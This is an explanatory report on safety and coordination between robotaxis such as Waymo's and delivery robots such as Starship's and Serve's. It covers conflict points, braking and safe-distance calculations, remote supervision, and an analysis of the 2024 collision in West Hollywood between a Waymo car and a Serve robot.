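# Automated cars and delivery robots on the same streets: safety and coordination

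## Where driverless cars and delivery robots meet

Driverless cars and delivery robots now travel city streets in several countries. The cars carry passengers at the speed of ordinary traffic. The robots carry meals and groceries, most of them along the pavement at walking pace, and have to enter the road wherever the pavement meets one. The cars and robots meet at crosswalks, driveways and kerbs, usually with no way to signal to each other what they will do next.

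An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. A robotaxi is a car that uses such a system to carry paying passengers. Sidewalk robots are small delivery robots that travel on sidewalks at about walking pace and cross roads at crosswalks. Road-going delivery robots use bike lanes or traffic lanes and may be as large as a van. Many US state laws, including Pennsylvania's, call a delivery robot that may use sidewalks and crosswalks a "personal delivery device."

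### The machines

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Most of its cars are Jaguar I-PACEs, electric sport utility vehicles about 4.7 metres long that weigh a little over two tonnes. The model can exceed 120 mph, but in service the posted limit applies, commonly 25 to 35 mph on US city streets. Each Jaguar has 29 cameras, plus lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. For its newer vehicles, Waymo cut the set to 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). These sensors go on the Ojai, a van from the Chinese maker Zeekr. The fleet had about 300 Ojais when Waymo opened them to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco,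 according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

The best-known sidewalk robot is a six-wheeled box with a lid, made by Starship Technologies, a company founded in Tallinn in 2014. The Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* lists the one in London's Science Museum as 697 mm long, 569 mm wide and 571 mm high, or 1,187 mm high with its flag and pole. The body is lower than the bonnet of most cars, so behind a parked car only the flag may be visible. The museum's robot weighs 25 kg with its pole, but a University of New Mexico student guide, *How do robots know where they’re going?*, gives 45 pounds (about 20 kg), and Starship Technologies' *Who we are* gives about 38 kg without cargo. The figures probably differ because they describe different models. The Jaguar has more than fifty times the mass of even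 a 38 kg robot. The robot's top speed is about 4 mph (6.4 km/h). It has twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light. Starship Technologies' *Robots and road users* (2022) gives a detection range of up to 90 metres for moving objects.

Road-going delivery robots are newer and less common than sidewalk robots. DoorDash, the US food delivery company, runs one called Dot in greater Phoenix, with a top speed of about 20 mph. In London, a company called Minimal has launched Bot, a compact electric vehicle for public roads, and plans road trials in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Minimal launches autonomous delivery vehicle built in London* (2026). The robots of Coco, a Los Angeles company, fit neither category neatly. They use sidewalks, bike lanes and road shoulders, much as a bicycle courier would, according to Sacra's *Coco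 Claims Largest Urban Fleet*. A robot that keeps up with bicycles is closer in speed to the cars around it than a sidewalk robot is, but it shares the road with them for most of its trip rather than only while crossing.

### Fleets and cities

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, up from 3,000 in February, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The company reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo counted 14 cities with public riders in September (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026), while Stumpf counts 15 in eight states. The difference is probably Las Vegas, which was one of four cities Waymo named in July (Quartz, 2026) and would make Nevada the eighth state.

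Starship Technologies' latest figures, from April 2026, are more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations and more than 125,000 road crossings a day (*Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream*, 2026). In November 2025, the company reported 2,700 robots and 100,000 crossings a day, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*.

| Operator | Machine | Latest count | Where |
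|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Robotaxi | About 4,000 (October 2026) | Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Denver, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego, San Francisco, Tampa; probably Las Vegas |
| Starship | Sidewalk robot | Over 3,000 (April 2026) | Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| Serve | Sidewalk robot, plus indoor hospital robots | Over 2,000 deployed since 2021; 792 active on an average day (April to June 2026) | Los Angeles and other US cities |
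| Coco | Sidewalk robot that also uses bike lanes and road shoulders | About 1,000 (August 2025) | Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami, Helsinki |

The daily crossing figures are a poor measure of growth. The Robot Report already gave a count of 125,000 a day in 2025, for "roads and driveways" together, while an older Starship Technologies page, *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, gives 140,000. Starship may have changed what it counts as a crossing. The company's lifetime totals are more useful. It reports about 200 million crossings and 22 million kilometres for 10 million deliveries, or about 20 crossings and 2.2 km per delivery, with one crossing every 110 metres. Some of those crossings may be driveways, and some will be on the empty trip back, but a robot clearly crosses roads many times per delivery.

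Serve Robotics (2026), which Uber spun off in 2021, defines its 792 daily active robots as the average number performing deliveries. The figure includes the hospital robots it acquired in 2026, so fewer than 792 were on pavements on a typical day, well under half of its headline fleet.

The fleets overlap most in Los Angeles, where Waymo, Serve and Coco all operate. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had over 900 cars there on about 310 square kilometres, or roughly three per square kilometre (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). By the same estimates, San Francisco, with over 1,200 cars, had about half that density, and Phoenix, with over 500, about a fifth. Miami has both Waymo's cars and Coco's robots. Serve expanded to Miami, Dallas and Atlanta in 2025, and Waymo now operates in all three. In greater Phoenix, robotaxis share the streets with DoorDash's Dot, and a government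 test zone in Beijing has both robotaxis and driverless delivery vehicles.

The overlap will probably widen, because the robots are also moving towards busier streets. In June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would leave US university campuses, where it had operated since 2018, and send more than 1,200 robots to deliver groceries in American and European cities. Other firms are taking up campus deliveries. Avride has 125 robots at Ohio State University, and they made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–2026 academic year, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026).

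### Conflict points along one delivery

Traffic engineers call a place where the paths of two road users cross, merge or separate, so that they can collide, a conflict point. A robot that carries a meal from a restaurant to a house may pass seven kinds:

1. Kerb ramp. The robot pauses at the edge of the traffic, and a car that misreads the pause may brake hard for a robot that is staying put or drive on towards one that is about to roll out.
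2. Crosswalk with a turning car. A car turning at the junction sweeps across the crosswalk while the robot is still on it, as a Waymo car did when it hit a Serve robot in West Hollywood in 2024.
3. Mid-block crossing. No signal stops the traffic here, so a robot that misjudges a gap, or comes out between parked cars, has vehicles bearing down on it at full speed.
4. Driveway. A car backing out crosses the pavement, and a robot less than 60 cm high can be out of sight behind its tail.
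5. Bike lane. A robot in the lane travels on the inside of the cars, and one that turns or pulls over can cut across it.
6. Passenger drop-off. A robotaxi stopping at the kerb can block the ramp that a robot needs, and its passenger can open a door into the robot's path.
7. Blocked pavement. Bins, scaffolding or a parked van can send a robot into the road at a spot where a car has no reason to expect one.

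The speed differential is the difference in speed between two road users whose paths meet. On this list, it is small at the driveway and the drop-off, where the car is also moving slowly, and largest at the mid-block crossing. Starship limits where its robots face a speed differential by mapping every delivery area in advance and letting them cross only at chosen points. These include zebra crossings and traffic lights, but also places with no markings.

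Who should go first at such a crossing is often unclear. Starship Technologies advised drivers in 2022 that they need not wait for a robot at a zebra or unmarked crossing, but must still obey the rules that protect pedestrians. A driver can tell a robot from a pedestrian at a glance, but an automated car may not. If its software treats the robot as a pedestrian, the car will stop for a robot that is waiting for the car to pass. Both then wait, which is harmless in itself, until one of them moves or a driver behind the car loses patience.

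### How a car decides what to do about a robot

An automated driving system repeatedly detects nearby objects, classifies them, predicts their movements and plans its own. Waymo first maps a new area's lane markers, kerbs and crosswalks so that the car can work out its exact position by matching sensor data to the map. As the car drives, software sorts the objects its sensors detect into classes such as pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The system uses each object's class and movement so far to predict several paths it might take. For these predictions, Waymo draws on more than 200 million miles of real driving and 20 billion in simulation. The system then chooses a trajectory and speed that fit the predictions. A separate collision-avoidance system can slow or stop the car if the main one fails to respond.

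An early mistake in this sequence carries through to the end. If the software classifies a robot waiting at a kerb ramp as a fixed object, like a litter bin, it will predict no movement, and the plan will leave no room for any. Classifying the robot as a pedestrian is safer, since the software will then predict that it will cross, but the predicted paths may still be wrong. Starship's robots sometimes start to cross and then quickly reverse when they detect a vehicle, which the company tells drivers is normal. People seldom walk straight backwards off a road. If the planner predicted that the robot would keep going and steered the car to pass behind it, the car would head towards the reversing robot.

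The robot goes through a simpler version of the same steps. It follows its map, looks for moving objects and waits if a vehicle is near. According to Starship Technologies' answers about pedestrian safety, the robot slows down when something is beside it and stops completely when something is in front. Stopping is the cautious choice on a pavement, but in the middle of a traffic lane it can leave a 38 kg robot in front of a car.

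### What remote supervisors do

A remote supervisor is a person who watches or steers a robot or car from elsewhere over a data link. The job differs between operators, and Waymo's agents do not drive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer specific requests from the car, which may use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At that ratio, agents cannot watch every car as it approaches a crosswalk.

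A remote agent could also do little in the last second before a collision. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels two metres in 150 milliseconds and more than three in 250, before the agent has seen anything or replied. Remote help suits a car that has already stopped and cannot work out how to proceed.

Remote staff can also give driverless cars wrong information. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies in 2026 for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven gave assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote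 agent. None of the companies would disclose how often remote staff step in. Tesla said its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

Starship has described its supervision of the robots in conflicting ways. Its pedestrian safety page says a remote assistant constantly monitors them, while its April 2026 announcement says they work "without active human supervision". The page is older, citing 4 million deliveries where the announcement cites 10 million, so the company has probably reduced its monitoring as the fleet grew. The University of New Mexico's guide to the robots says a human can take control at any time, which matters most when a robot is stuck halfway across a road.

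Robotaxis and delivery robots usually belong to different companies, and a Waymo agent cannot contact a Serve robot or its supervisor. Avride, which develops both driverless cars and delivery robots, is one of the few firms that could link the two within a single fleet. Engineers have proposed radio messages between road users, known as V2X (vehicle-to-everything), as a common channel. Without one, the car and the robot each have only the other's position and movement to go by.

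## A robot crossing in front of a car, worked through with numbers

The width of a road and the speed of its traffic determine how long a robot and a car have to react to each other. A sidewalk robot moving at 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres a second, needs 8.4 seconds to cross a four-lane road 14 metres wide. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres a second, so it travels 113 metres in that time.

A car's stopping distance is the distance it rolls before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking, or vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At about 13.4 m/s, with a delay of half a second, the car rolls 6.7 metres before the brakes act. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² adds 30 metres, for a total of 37, while hard braking at 7 m/s² adds 13, for a total of 20. UN rules for automated lane keeping treat any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, according to an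 overview by IEEE (2022), an engineers' association.

If the robot sets off when the car is 113 metres away, and the car detects it at once, the car has 76 metres more than it needs for a gentle stop, so it could wait 5.7 seconds before braking. But a car at 30 mph covers the 90-metre maximum range of Starship's sensors in 6.7 seconds, and by then the robot has travelled 11 metres and is still in the last lane. So even when its sensors show an empty road, the robot cannot be sure of getting across before a car arrives, and it depends on a traffic light or on the car slowing down.

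### One change at a time

The conditions in the table change one at a time. The wet-road figure assumes that hard braking slows the car at only 4 m/s². The last row uses an example distance of 15 metres, for reasons given below.

| Change | Car's distance from the robot when it has to react | Gentle stop | Hard stop | Room to spare with a gentle stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 m | 37 m | 20 m | 76 m |
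| Wet road | 113 m | 37 m | 29 m | 76 m |
| Car at 45 mph | 113 m | 78 m | 39 m | 35 m |
| Robot stops halfway | 57 m | 37 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Parked van hides the robot | 15 m | 37 m | 20 m | None, even with a hard stop |

Rain makes little difference here unless the car has to brake hard, because a wet road still has enough grip for a gentle stop. Speed matters more, because going from 30 to 45 mph multiplies the braking distance by 2.25. A car that stayed at 45 mph would reach the crossing while the robot was in the third lane. It can still stop gently, but it has less than two seconds to start braking.

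A robot that stops halfway is harmless if the car is far off and already slowing. The risk is greater if the car plans to pass behind it. A car 65 metres away, in the second lane from the robot's kerb and travelling at a steady 30 mph, would pass about 0.7 seconds after the robot left its path. If the robot halts in that path after 6 metres, the car is 17 metres away and needs 20 to stop, so it hits the robot at about 14 mph despite braking hard. Two changes together are also worse than either alone. At 45 mph, a car that ignored the robot until it stopped halfway would have 28 metres left and would hit it at about 27 mph.

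The parked van removes the margin because it hides the robot and the car from each other. The robot can no longer wait for a gap of 113 metres, and the car might be at any distance when the robot rolls out. Even Starship's flag would not show above a van. If the car passes one metre from the van's side, the robot reaches the car's path 0.6 seconds after coming into view, and the half-second delay uses up nearly all of that time. A car travelling at 30 mph will hit the robot however hard it brakes if it is between 8 and 20 metres away when the robot appears. If it is 15 metres away, it will hit the robot at 18 mph.

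Slowing down shrinks this danger zone but doesn't eliminate it. At 17 mph, the zone runs only from about 5 to 8 metres. A Waymo car was travelling at that speed on 23 January 2026 when a nine-year-old stepped out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The investigation is still open. A child hurrying across a road moves faster than a sidewalk robot, so the car has even less time to stop. A car would have to pass the van at about 3 mph to be sure of stopping for anything that might emerge a metre from its path.

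### In the same lane

Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. In a single lane, it is the gap between them divided by the difference in their speeds. When a blocked pavement forces a sidewalk robot into the road, a car at 30 mph closes on it from behind at 11.7 metres a second. From 40 metres, the time to collision is 3.4 seconds. It would be 3.0 seconds if the robot were stationary, so the robot's movement adds only 0.4 seconds. For a road-going robot at 20 mph, the top speed of DoorDash's Dot, the time to collision from the same distance is 8.9 seconds.

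The car also needs much less distance to slow to the faster robot's speed. With a half-second delay and gentle braking, it needs a gap of 29 metres behind the sidewalk robot and under 6 metres behind the road-going one.

Time to collision does not show how hard a car would have to brake. Three seconds from a stationary robot, a car at 30 mph is 40 metres away and can stop gently, but a car at 45 mph is 60 metres away and would need 78 metres to stop gently. Human drivers do not seem to allow for this. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (Chen, Zhao and Peng, 2017) cites earlier research in which drivers began to brake at about the same time to collision whatever the speeds, which would mean harder braking at higher speeds.

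Time to collision is often undefined at a crossing, because the two road users are not on course to collide. Chen and colleagues therefore used time advantage, which is the time between one road user leaving a shared spot and the other arriving. They recorded 2,973 encounters with pedestrians at one crossing in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using sensors on university buses. They estimated time advantage as the difference between the times the vehicle and the pedestrian need to reach the crossing point. If a robot 5 metres from that point needs 3 seconds to reach it and a car 80 metres away needs 6, the time advantage is 3 seconds. Near-miss studies measure much the same interval from recorded movements and call it post-encroachment time.

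### Do speed differences cause crashes?

In 1964, David Solomon studied 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of US rural highway and found that crash rates were lowest for vehicles near the average speed and rose for those above and below it. Cirillo found the same U-shaped pattern on interstate freeways in 1968. Ezra Hauer suggested in 1971 that this happens because drivers whose speed is further from the median overtake or are overtaken more often, and each overtaking is a chance for a crash.

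The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) describes two problems with the early studies. The speeds of the crashed vehicles came from police reports, drivers and third parties, whose estimates may be wrong. The studies also exaggerated the risk of driving slowly, because many of the slow vehicles were slowing to turn or had just entered the road, while the researchers had measured normal traffic speeds away from junctions. When West and Dunn reported on 114 better-documented Indiana crashes in 1971, turning vehicles accounted for 44 percent of them. Without those crashes, risk hardly varied within 15 mph of the average speed, though it was still six times the average for vehicles going much faster or slower.

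Newer studies cast further doubt on the slow side of the curve, which shows extra risk for vehicles travelling below average speed. *How do speed differences affect road safety*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that studies that leave out manoeuvring vehicles find extra risk only for drivers going faster than average. SWOV accepts that roads with larger speed differences have more crashes, but says the link is impossible to quantify. Rune Elvik reached that view in 2014 after reviewing 13 studies.

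Comparing whole roads can also mislead. *A Case Controlled Study of Driving Speed and Crash Risk* uses a simple model of a vehicle meeting a pedestrian to show how grouped data can suggest a relationship that does not hold for individual drivers, an error known as the ecological fallacy. For example, a road with many junctions may have both a wide spread of speeds and many crashes, without the spread causing the crashes. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Speed Crash Modification Factors (CMFs) Using SHRP2 Roadway Information Database* (2024) found that the spread of speeds was the speed measure most strongly related to crashes on rural highways and freeways. On urban and suburban main roads, where delivery robots are more likely to be, the most strongly related measure was the gap between the posted limit and the average speed.

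None of these studies included delivery robots. The main objection to the early ones is that they counted turning and entering vehicles, which newer studies leave out to isolate the risk of driving slowly. A sidewalk robot on a road is nearly always crossing it, so its risk is the kind the newer studies leave out. A road-going robot is closer to the slow drivers they do cover. At 20 mph in 30 mph traffic, it is 10 mph below the average, which is within the range where West and Dunn found crash risk to be flat, although their data came from a highway with limits of 40 to 65 mph.

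Hauer's reasoning about overtaking also favours the faster robot. On a road with 600 cars an hour travelling at 30 mph in one direction, about 6 cars would overtake a 20 mph robot for each kilometre it travels, compared with about 88 for a robot at 6 km/h.

### Energy in a collision

A faster robot can do more harm to a pedestrian or cyclist it hits. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 40 kg sidewalk robot at 6 km/h carries about 56 joules, while a road-going robot of about 160 kg at 20 mph carries about 6,400 joules, or 115 times as much. The extra mass accounts for a factor of four and the extra speed for a factor of 29.

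In a collision between a car and a delivery robot, most of the energy comes from the car. A 2.1-tonne robotaxi at 30 mph carries about 190,000 joules. Its passengers would hardly feel the impact. If the robot stayed against the front of the car, a 40 kg robot crossing its path would slow the car by about 0.6 mph, and a 160 kg robot by about 2 mph. In US crashes serious enough for a vehicle to be towed away, fewer than 5 in 100 occupants had moderate or worse injuries when the speed change was 10 mph or less, according to the Federal Highway Administration's 1998 review. Hard braking can be more dangerous to passengers than the impact, as the 2026 crash in Tallinn showed.

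A person in the robot's place would fare far worse. The same review cites European figures from 1995 showing that 5 percent of pedestrians hit at 20 mph died, as did 45 percent of those hit at 30 mph. This is good reason for a car to brake hard when it cannot distinguish a robot from a child emerging from behind a van.

### A formula for a safe distance

How much room should a car leave? Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed an answer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and wanted rules that an engineer could check mathematically. Their starting point was the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. For one vehicle behind another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

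d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

- d is the gap between the front of the rear vehicle and the back of the one ahead. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.
- v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles.
- ρ (rho) is the rear vehicle's response time.
- a is the most the rear vehicle might accelerate during that time.
- b₁ is the least deceleration the rear vehicle will apply after responding.
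- b₂ is the greatest deceleration the front vehicle is expected to apply.

The formula covers a bad case where the front vehicle brakes hard while the rear one is still speeding up. The rear vehicle then brakes, and d is just enough for both to stop without touching. Once the gap falls below d, the rear vehicle has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake by at least b₁ until the gap is safe again. A collision can happen only after the gap falls below d, so a vehicle that always responds this way will not run into the one ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this same-lane result with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

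For a car at 30 mph with a response time of half a second, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and gentle braking of 3 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 41 metres behind a robot at 6 km/h and 38 metres behind one at 20 mph. This assumes b₂ is 10 m/s², the limit that German rules let automated lane-keeping systems assume for vehicles ahead. At 40 metres, the car is slightly too close to the slow robot but far enough from the fast one.

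The two distances are much closer together than the times to collision, which were 3.4 and 8.9 seconds. Time to collision assumes that the robot ahead will keep its speed, while the formula allows for it to stop abruptly. If a 20 mph robot can brake that hard, its speed shortens the safe distance for the car behind by only about 4 metres.

The result depends heavily on the chosen values. With hard braking of 7 m/s² instead of 3, the safe distance behind the slow robot falls from 41 metres to 22. Setting b₂ very high covers more emergencies but makes the car drive so cautiously that it holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values.

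For pedestrians "or other road users", the model uses the same method but needs different values, a likely route and a rule about who has priority. With a half-second delay and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, a standing pedestrian needs a clear space of 50 centimetres. With the same settings, a robot moving at 6 km/h needs just under 3 metres. The 2017 paper gives about 15 metres for a person running at 10 km/h, but its own settings produce about 5 metres, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

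If a robot enters the road while a car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake, even if it has priority, such as a green light. If the robot enters when the car is too close to stop, then under the model the car is not responsible for a collision. With the values above, the safe distance for a robot standing in the car's path is 42 metres.

The model is more lenient on the car when road users are hidden. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a driver who assumed the worst about every blind spot could not drive normally, so the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dart out. A car passing the parked van at 30 mph could therefore hit the robot and not be at fault under the model.

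### What a car may assume about a robot

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the minimum that safety models for automated cars must assume about other road users. The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. The standard covers pedestrians who cross against the signal and road users hidden by buildings or vehicles. It specifies which properties need a limit, such as speed and response time, but developers must find the values. According to IEEE, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction, such as a car mistaking a robot for a litter bin.

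The 2022 overview divides road users other than the automated car into pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles. It does not mention delivery robots. For road users crossing at or near a crosswalk, it gives assumptions for the first three categories but marks vehicles "N/A". If a robot counts as a vehicle, the overview would give no assumptions for it in the scenario where it most often meets cars.

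It does not fit easily among vulnerable road users either. Connected Automated Driving's *Vulnerable road user*, a glossary entry based on other standards, lists only people, including cyclists, horse riders and users of mobility scooters.

Assuming the robot moves like a pedestrian would get its speed about right. Studies listed in the overview found average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres a second, and the robot travels at 1.67. The assumption would be less reliable when the robot reverses halfway across.

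An amendment, IEEE 2846a, may have filled the gap. IEEE says in its public summary that the amendment adds lane-change scenarios and "additional types of road users", but does not name those types. IEEE (2026) listed eight voting companies in the working group that May, including Waymo, Zoox and Uber. None of the eight makes sidewalk robots.

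## The 2024 collision between a Waymo car and a Serve robot in West Hollywood

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in West Hollywood, a city bordering Los Angeles, hit a Serve delivery robot on a crosswalk at 4 mph. The car had no passengers, and Waymo reported no injuries. Landes, in *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection*, called it one of the first documented crashes between two different autonomous systems. Both machines were moving slowly, so the difference in speed that makes mid-block crossings dangerous played little part. The difficulty was predicting the robot's movements, as it stopped partway across and then set off again while the car was turning.

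### What happened

Waymo filed a crash report under the federal Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. TechCrunch, a technology news site, published an article on 31 December about a viral video of the collision, with statements from both companies. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9560* (2025) is a copy of Waymo's filing with the day and street names blacked out. It gives the city as Los Angeles and does not name the robot's maker, so its link to the West Hollywood collision is an inference, but a strong one because the month, the right turn, the time after dark and the speed of 4 mph all match.

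Put together, the accounts give this sequence:

1. At 6:59 pm, in clear weather, the car was heading east towards a green light with its right indicator on and nobody at the wheel.
2. As it began to turn, the robot was crossing on the crosswalk, facing a steady red hand, the US "don't walk" signal.
3. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane.
4. The car carried on turning, into the rightmost lane.
5. The robot set off again. The car braked, and its front hit the robot at 4 mph.

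The lane positions suggest that the robot was crossing the street the car was entering and had only one lane left before the kerb. That fits *Unusual accident in Los Angeles*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of the TechCrunch article, which describes the robot as trying to get onto the pavement.

| | Waymo's federal report | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Signal facing the robot | Steady red hand | Unclear from the video |
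| Braking by the car | Not mentioned | Car braked before contact |
| Damage | To both machines | To neither machine |
| After the collision | Not mentioned | Both drove on after a short stop |

The accounts of the damage probably don't conflict. A video shot at night would not show a scratched bumper or a cracked sensor cover, and Waymo had until January to inspect its car before filing. It is harder to establish what the signal showed. Only Waymo has described it, and the red hand helps Waymo's case. But the car's cameras would have recorded the signal, and Waymo was reporting to a federal regulator.

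A pedestrian signal can show a red hand while cars travelling in the same direction have a green light. At most US junctions, the walk signal comes on with the green, then changes to a flashing hand and finally a steady one, sometimes before the green ends. Where pedestrians have to press a button, the hand stays red if nobody presses it. The robot may therefore have entered the crosswalk against the signal, or it may have entered in time and been too slow to finish. Waymo's report gives the robot's signal only at the moment the car began to turn.

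### An "inanimate object"

Waymo told TechCrunch that its system had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that the system drives more cautiously around pedestrians and children. The label is accurate, but it omits whether the object can move by itself, which matters most when a car is turning.

As with a robot waiting at a kerb ramp, the label affects the path the software predicts. Developers train prediction models on huge numbers of recorded pedestrians, so the models predict several possible paths for a person standing in the middle of a crosswalk, and most of these lead to the kerb. For an object with no typical behaviour to learn from, a common fallback is to assume it will keep its present speed and direction. The software then predicts that a stopped robot will stay still, so it treats the lane beside the robot as free.

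The label also affects how much risk the car takes. Planning software usually weighs the harm of a collision against delay, and hitting a plastic box is far less serious than hitting a child. The car may therefore pass a box faster and more closely than it would pass a person.

Waymo has not published how its software classified the robot, and "inanimate object" may be a spokesperson's shorthand for something more detailed. The car braked, so its system must have eventually detected or predicted a collision and cannot have treated the robot as a fixture until contact.

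Other Waymo reports from the same period fit the idea that the cars are more cautious around people than around objects. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9682* describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that stayed stopped at a green light that same month because a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13564* describes a car that began a right turn on green in December 2025 and then stopped for pedestrians. In contrast, a Waymo car in Los Angeles hit a plastic crate at 16 mph in December 2024, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9287*. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9561* describes another car that stopped for a closed gate arm, moved off after the arm had risen for a different vehicle, and hit it at 4 mph. The gate arm is the closest parallel to the robot because it is also an inanimate object that moves. These are all crash reports, so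 they leave out the many objects that the cars avoided.

Extra caution can also lead to collisions. Both of the cars that yielded to pedestrians were involved in collisions while stationary, one with a car that tried to pass from behind and the other with a scooter rider. In a similar crash in February 2026, described in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14099*, a Waymo car slowed for a pedestrian during a right turn on green and was involved in a collision with an SUV. If Waymo's cars treated every crate and drifting bag as a child, they would stop suddenly far more often, and other road users would run into them.

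NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was already investigating Waymo's trouble with objects at the time of the collision. The investigation, opened in 2024, covered 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. In each one, a Waymo car was the only vehicle being driven in a collision, or it may have broken traffic law. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A software change that makes cars avoid barriers would not necessarily enable them to predict that a stationary robot may start moving.

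### Why the restart was hard to predict

A person who stops in a crosswalk gives clues about what they will do next, such as glancing at the driver, waving or stepping back. A robot may stop to give way, wait for its supervisor or correct its route, or because of a fault, and it looks much the same in every case. The Serve robot's stop may have made the collision more likely, because if it had kept moving, its speed alone would have indicated that it was going to cross the car's lane.

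By a rough estimate, the car could have stopped if it had responded as soon as the robot moved. The estimate assumes that the lanes were 3.5 metres wide and that the robot had stopped in the middle of its lane, about 2 metres from the car's path. If the robot accelerated at 1 m/s² to 6 km/h, it would have needed about two seconds to reach that path. A car turning at 10 mph covers 9 metres in that time and can stop gently in less than 6 metres, including a half-second delay.

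Responding that early is difficult because the robot would have moved less than 5 centimetres in the first 0.3 seconds, which software can hardly distinguish from measurement error. But that accounts for only part of the delay. If the car was braking hard, at 7 m/s², it would have taken about 0.4 seconds to slow from 10 mph to 4, so the brakes came on well over a second after the robot set off. A likely explanation is that the software had detected the movement but predicted that the robot would stop again before reaching the car's lane. The robot may also have been nearer or faster than assumed here.

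The car hit the robot at 4 mph and, with hard braking, would have stopped in about another 23 centimetres. It would have missed the robot if it had braked a twentieth of a second earlier, or if it had been turning at 9 mph when it began to brake at the same spot. A little of the caution that Waymo's cars show towards pedestrians would have been enough to prevent the collision.

### Research on unfamiliar objects

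Driving software can learn to handle delivery robots better without engineers labeling every new model by hand. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave, Ramanan and colleagues (2022) observed that the usual tests for driving software score common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, and neglect rare ones, such as strollers and debris. They scored all the classes, gave partial credit for sensible errors such as mistaking a child for an adult, and trained detectors to share what they learned about common classes with related rare ones. A delivery robot has no obvious relative among these classes, since it is the size of a stroller, moves like a pedestrian and has a box-shaped body.

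In *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Najibi, Ji, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo tried to do without fixed object classes. They estimated how points moved between successive lidar scans and treated each group of points that moved together as an object. With these automatic labels, they trained models to detect moving objects of any kind and predict their paths. Such training could teach the software that low boxes on wheels tend to move, even if nobody had labeled them as robots. Because the method depends on motion, it has the most difficulty with a robot that is standing still.

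Waymo has since added a component that uses general knowledge to interpret rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. It was trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The component is probably too slow to help in the last second before a collision, but it could recognise a delivery robot while the car is approaching the junction. The planner could then allow for the robot starting to move again at any point during the turn.

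### The robot and its supervisor

Serve told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor was overseeing the robot, which was its standard practice at crossings. Serve had done this since at least 2022, when it introduced robots that could travel without supervision on certain pavements. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said at the time that the video feed was off for most of a trip but that the robots "turn video on while crossing intersections", as quoted by FreightWaves.

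Serve Robotics' annual report for 2024, *Form 10-K*, describes several safeguards that should have applied in West Hollywood. Serve trained its supervisors to cross legally and safely. The robot's software estimated the risk of a collision with nearby vehicles and could stop the robot to avoid one. If a supervisor steered the robot into danger, the robot was supposed to override the command and brake.

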